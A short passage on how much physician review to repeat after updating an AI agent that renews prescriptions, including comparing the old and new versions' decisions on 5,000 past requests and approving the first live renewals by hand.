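How much review to repeat depends on the change. A corrected clinic address needs only a quick test. If the instructions about one drug change, the agent should return to prior approval for that drug. A new underlying model can change any of the agent's behaviour, including answers that nobody meant to alter, so the agent should repeat the whole sequence, starting with a silent run.

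Repeating the review after an update takes less work for prescription renewals, because the old and new versions can decide the same requests from the same information. Physicians can start with the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 4 percent of 5,000 past requests, physicians can check every changed decision by reviewing 200 cases. They should also review a random sample of the other requests, since both versions may make the same mistake. The comparison doesn't test the new version's questions to patients, which might miss something the old version would have asked about. Physicians should therefore also approve the new version's first live renewals before they reach a pharmacy.
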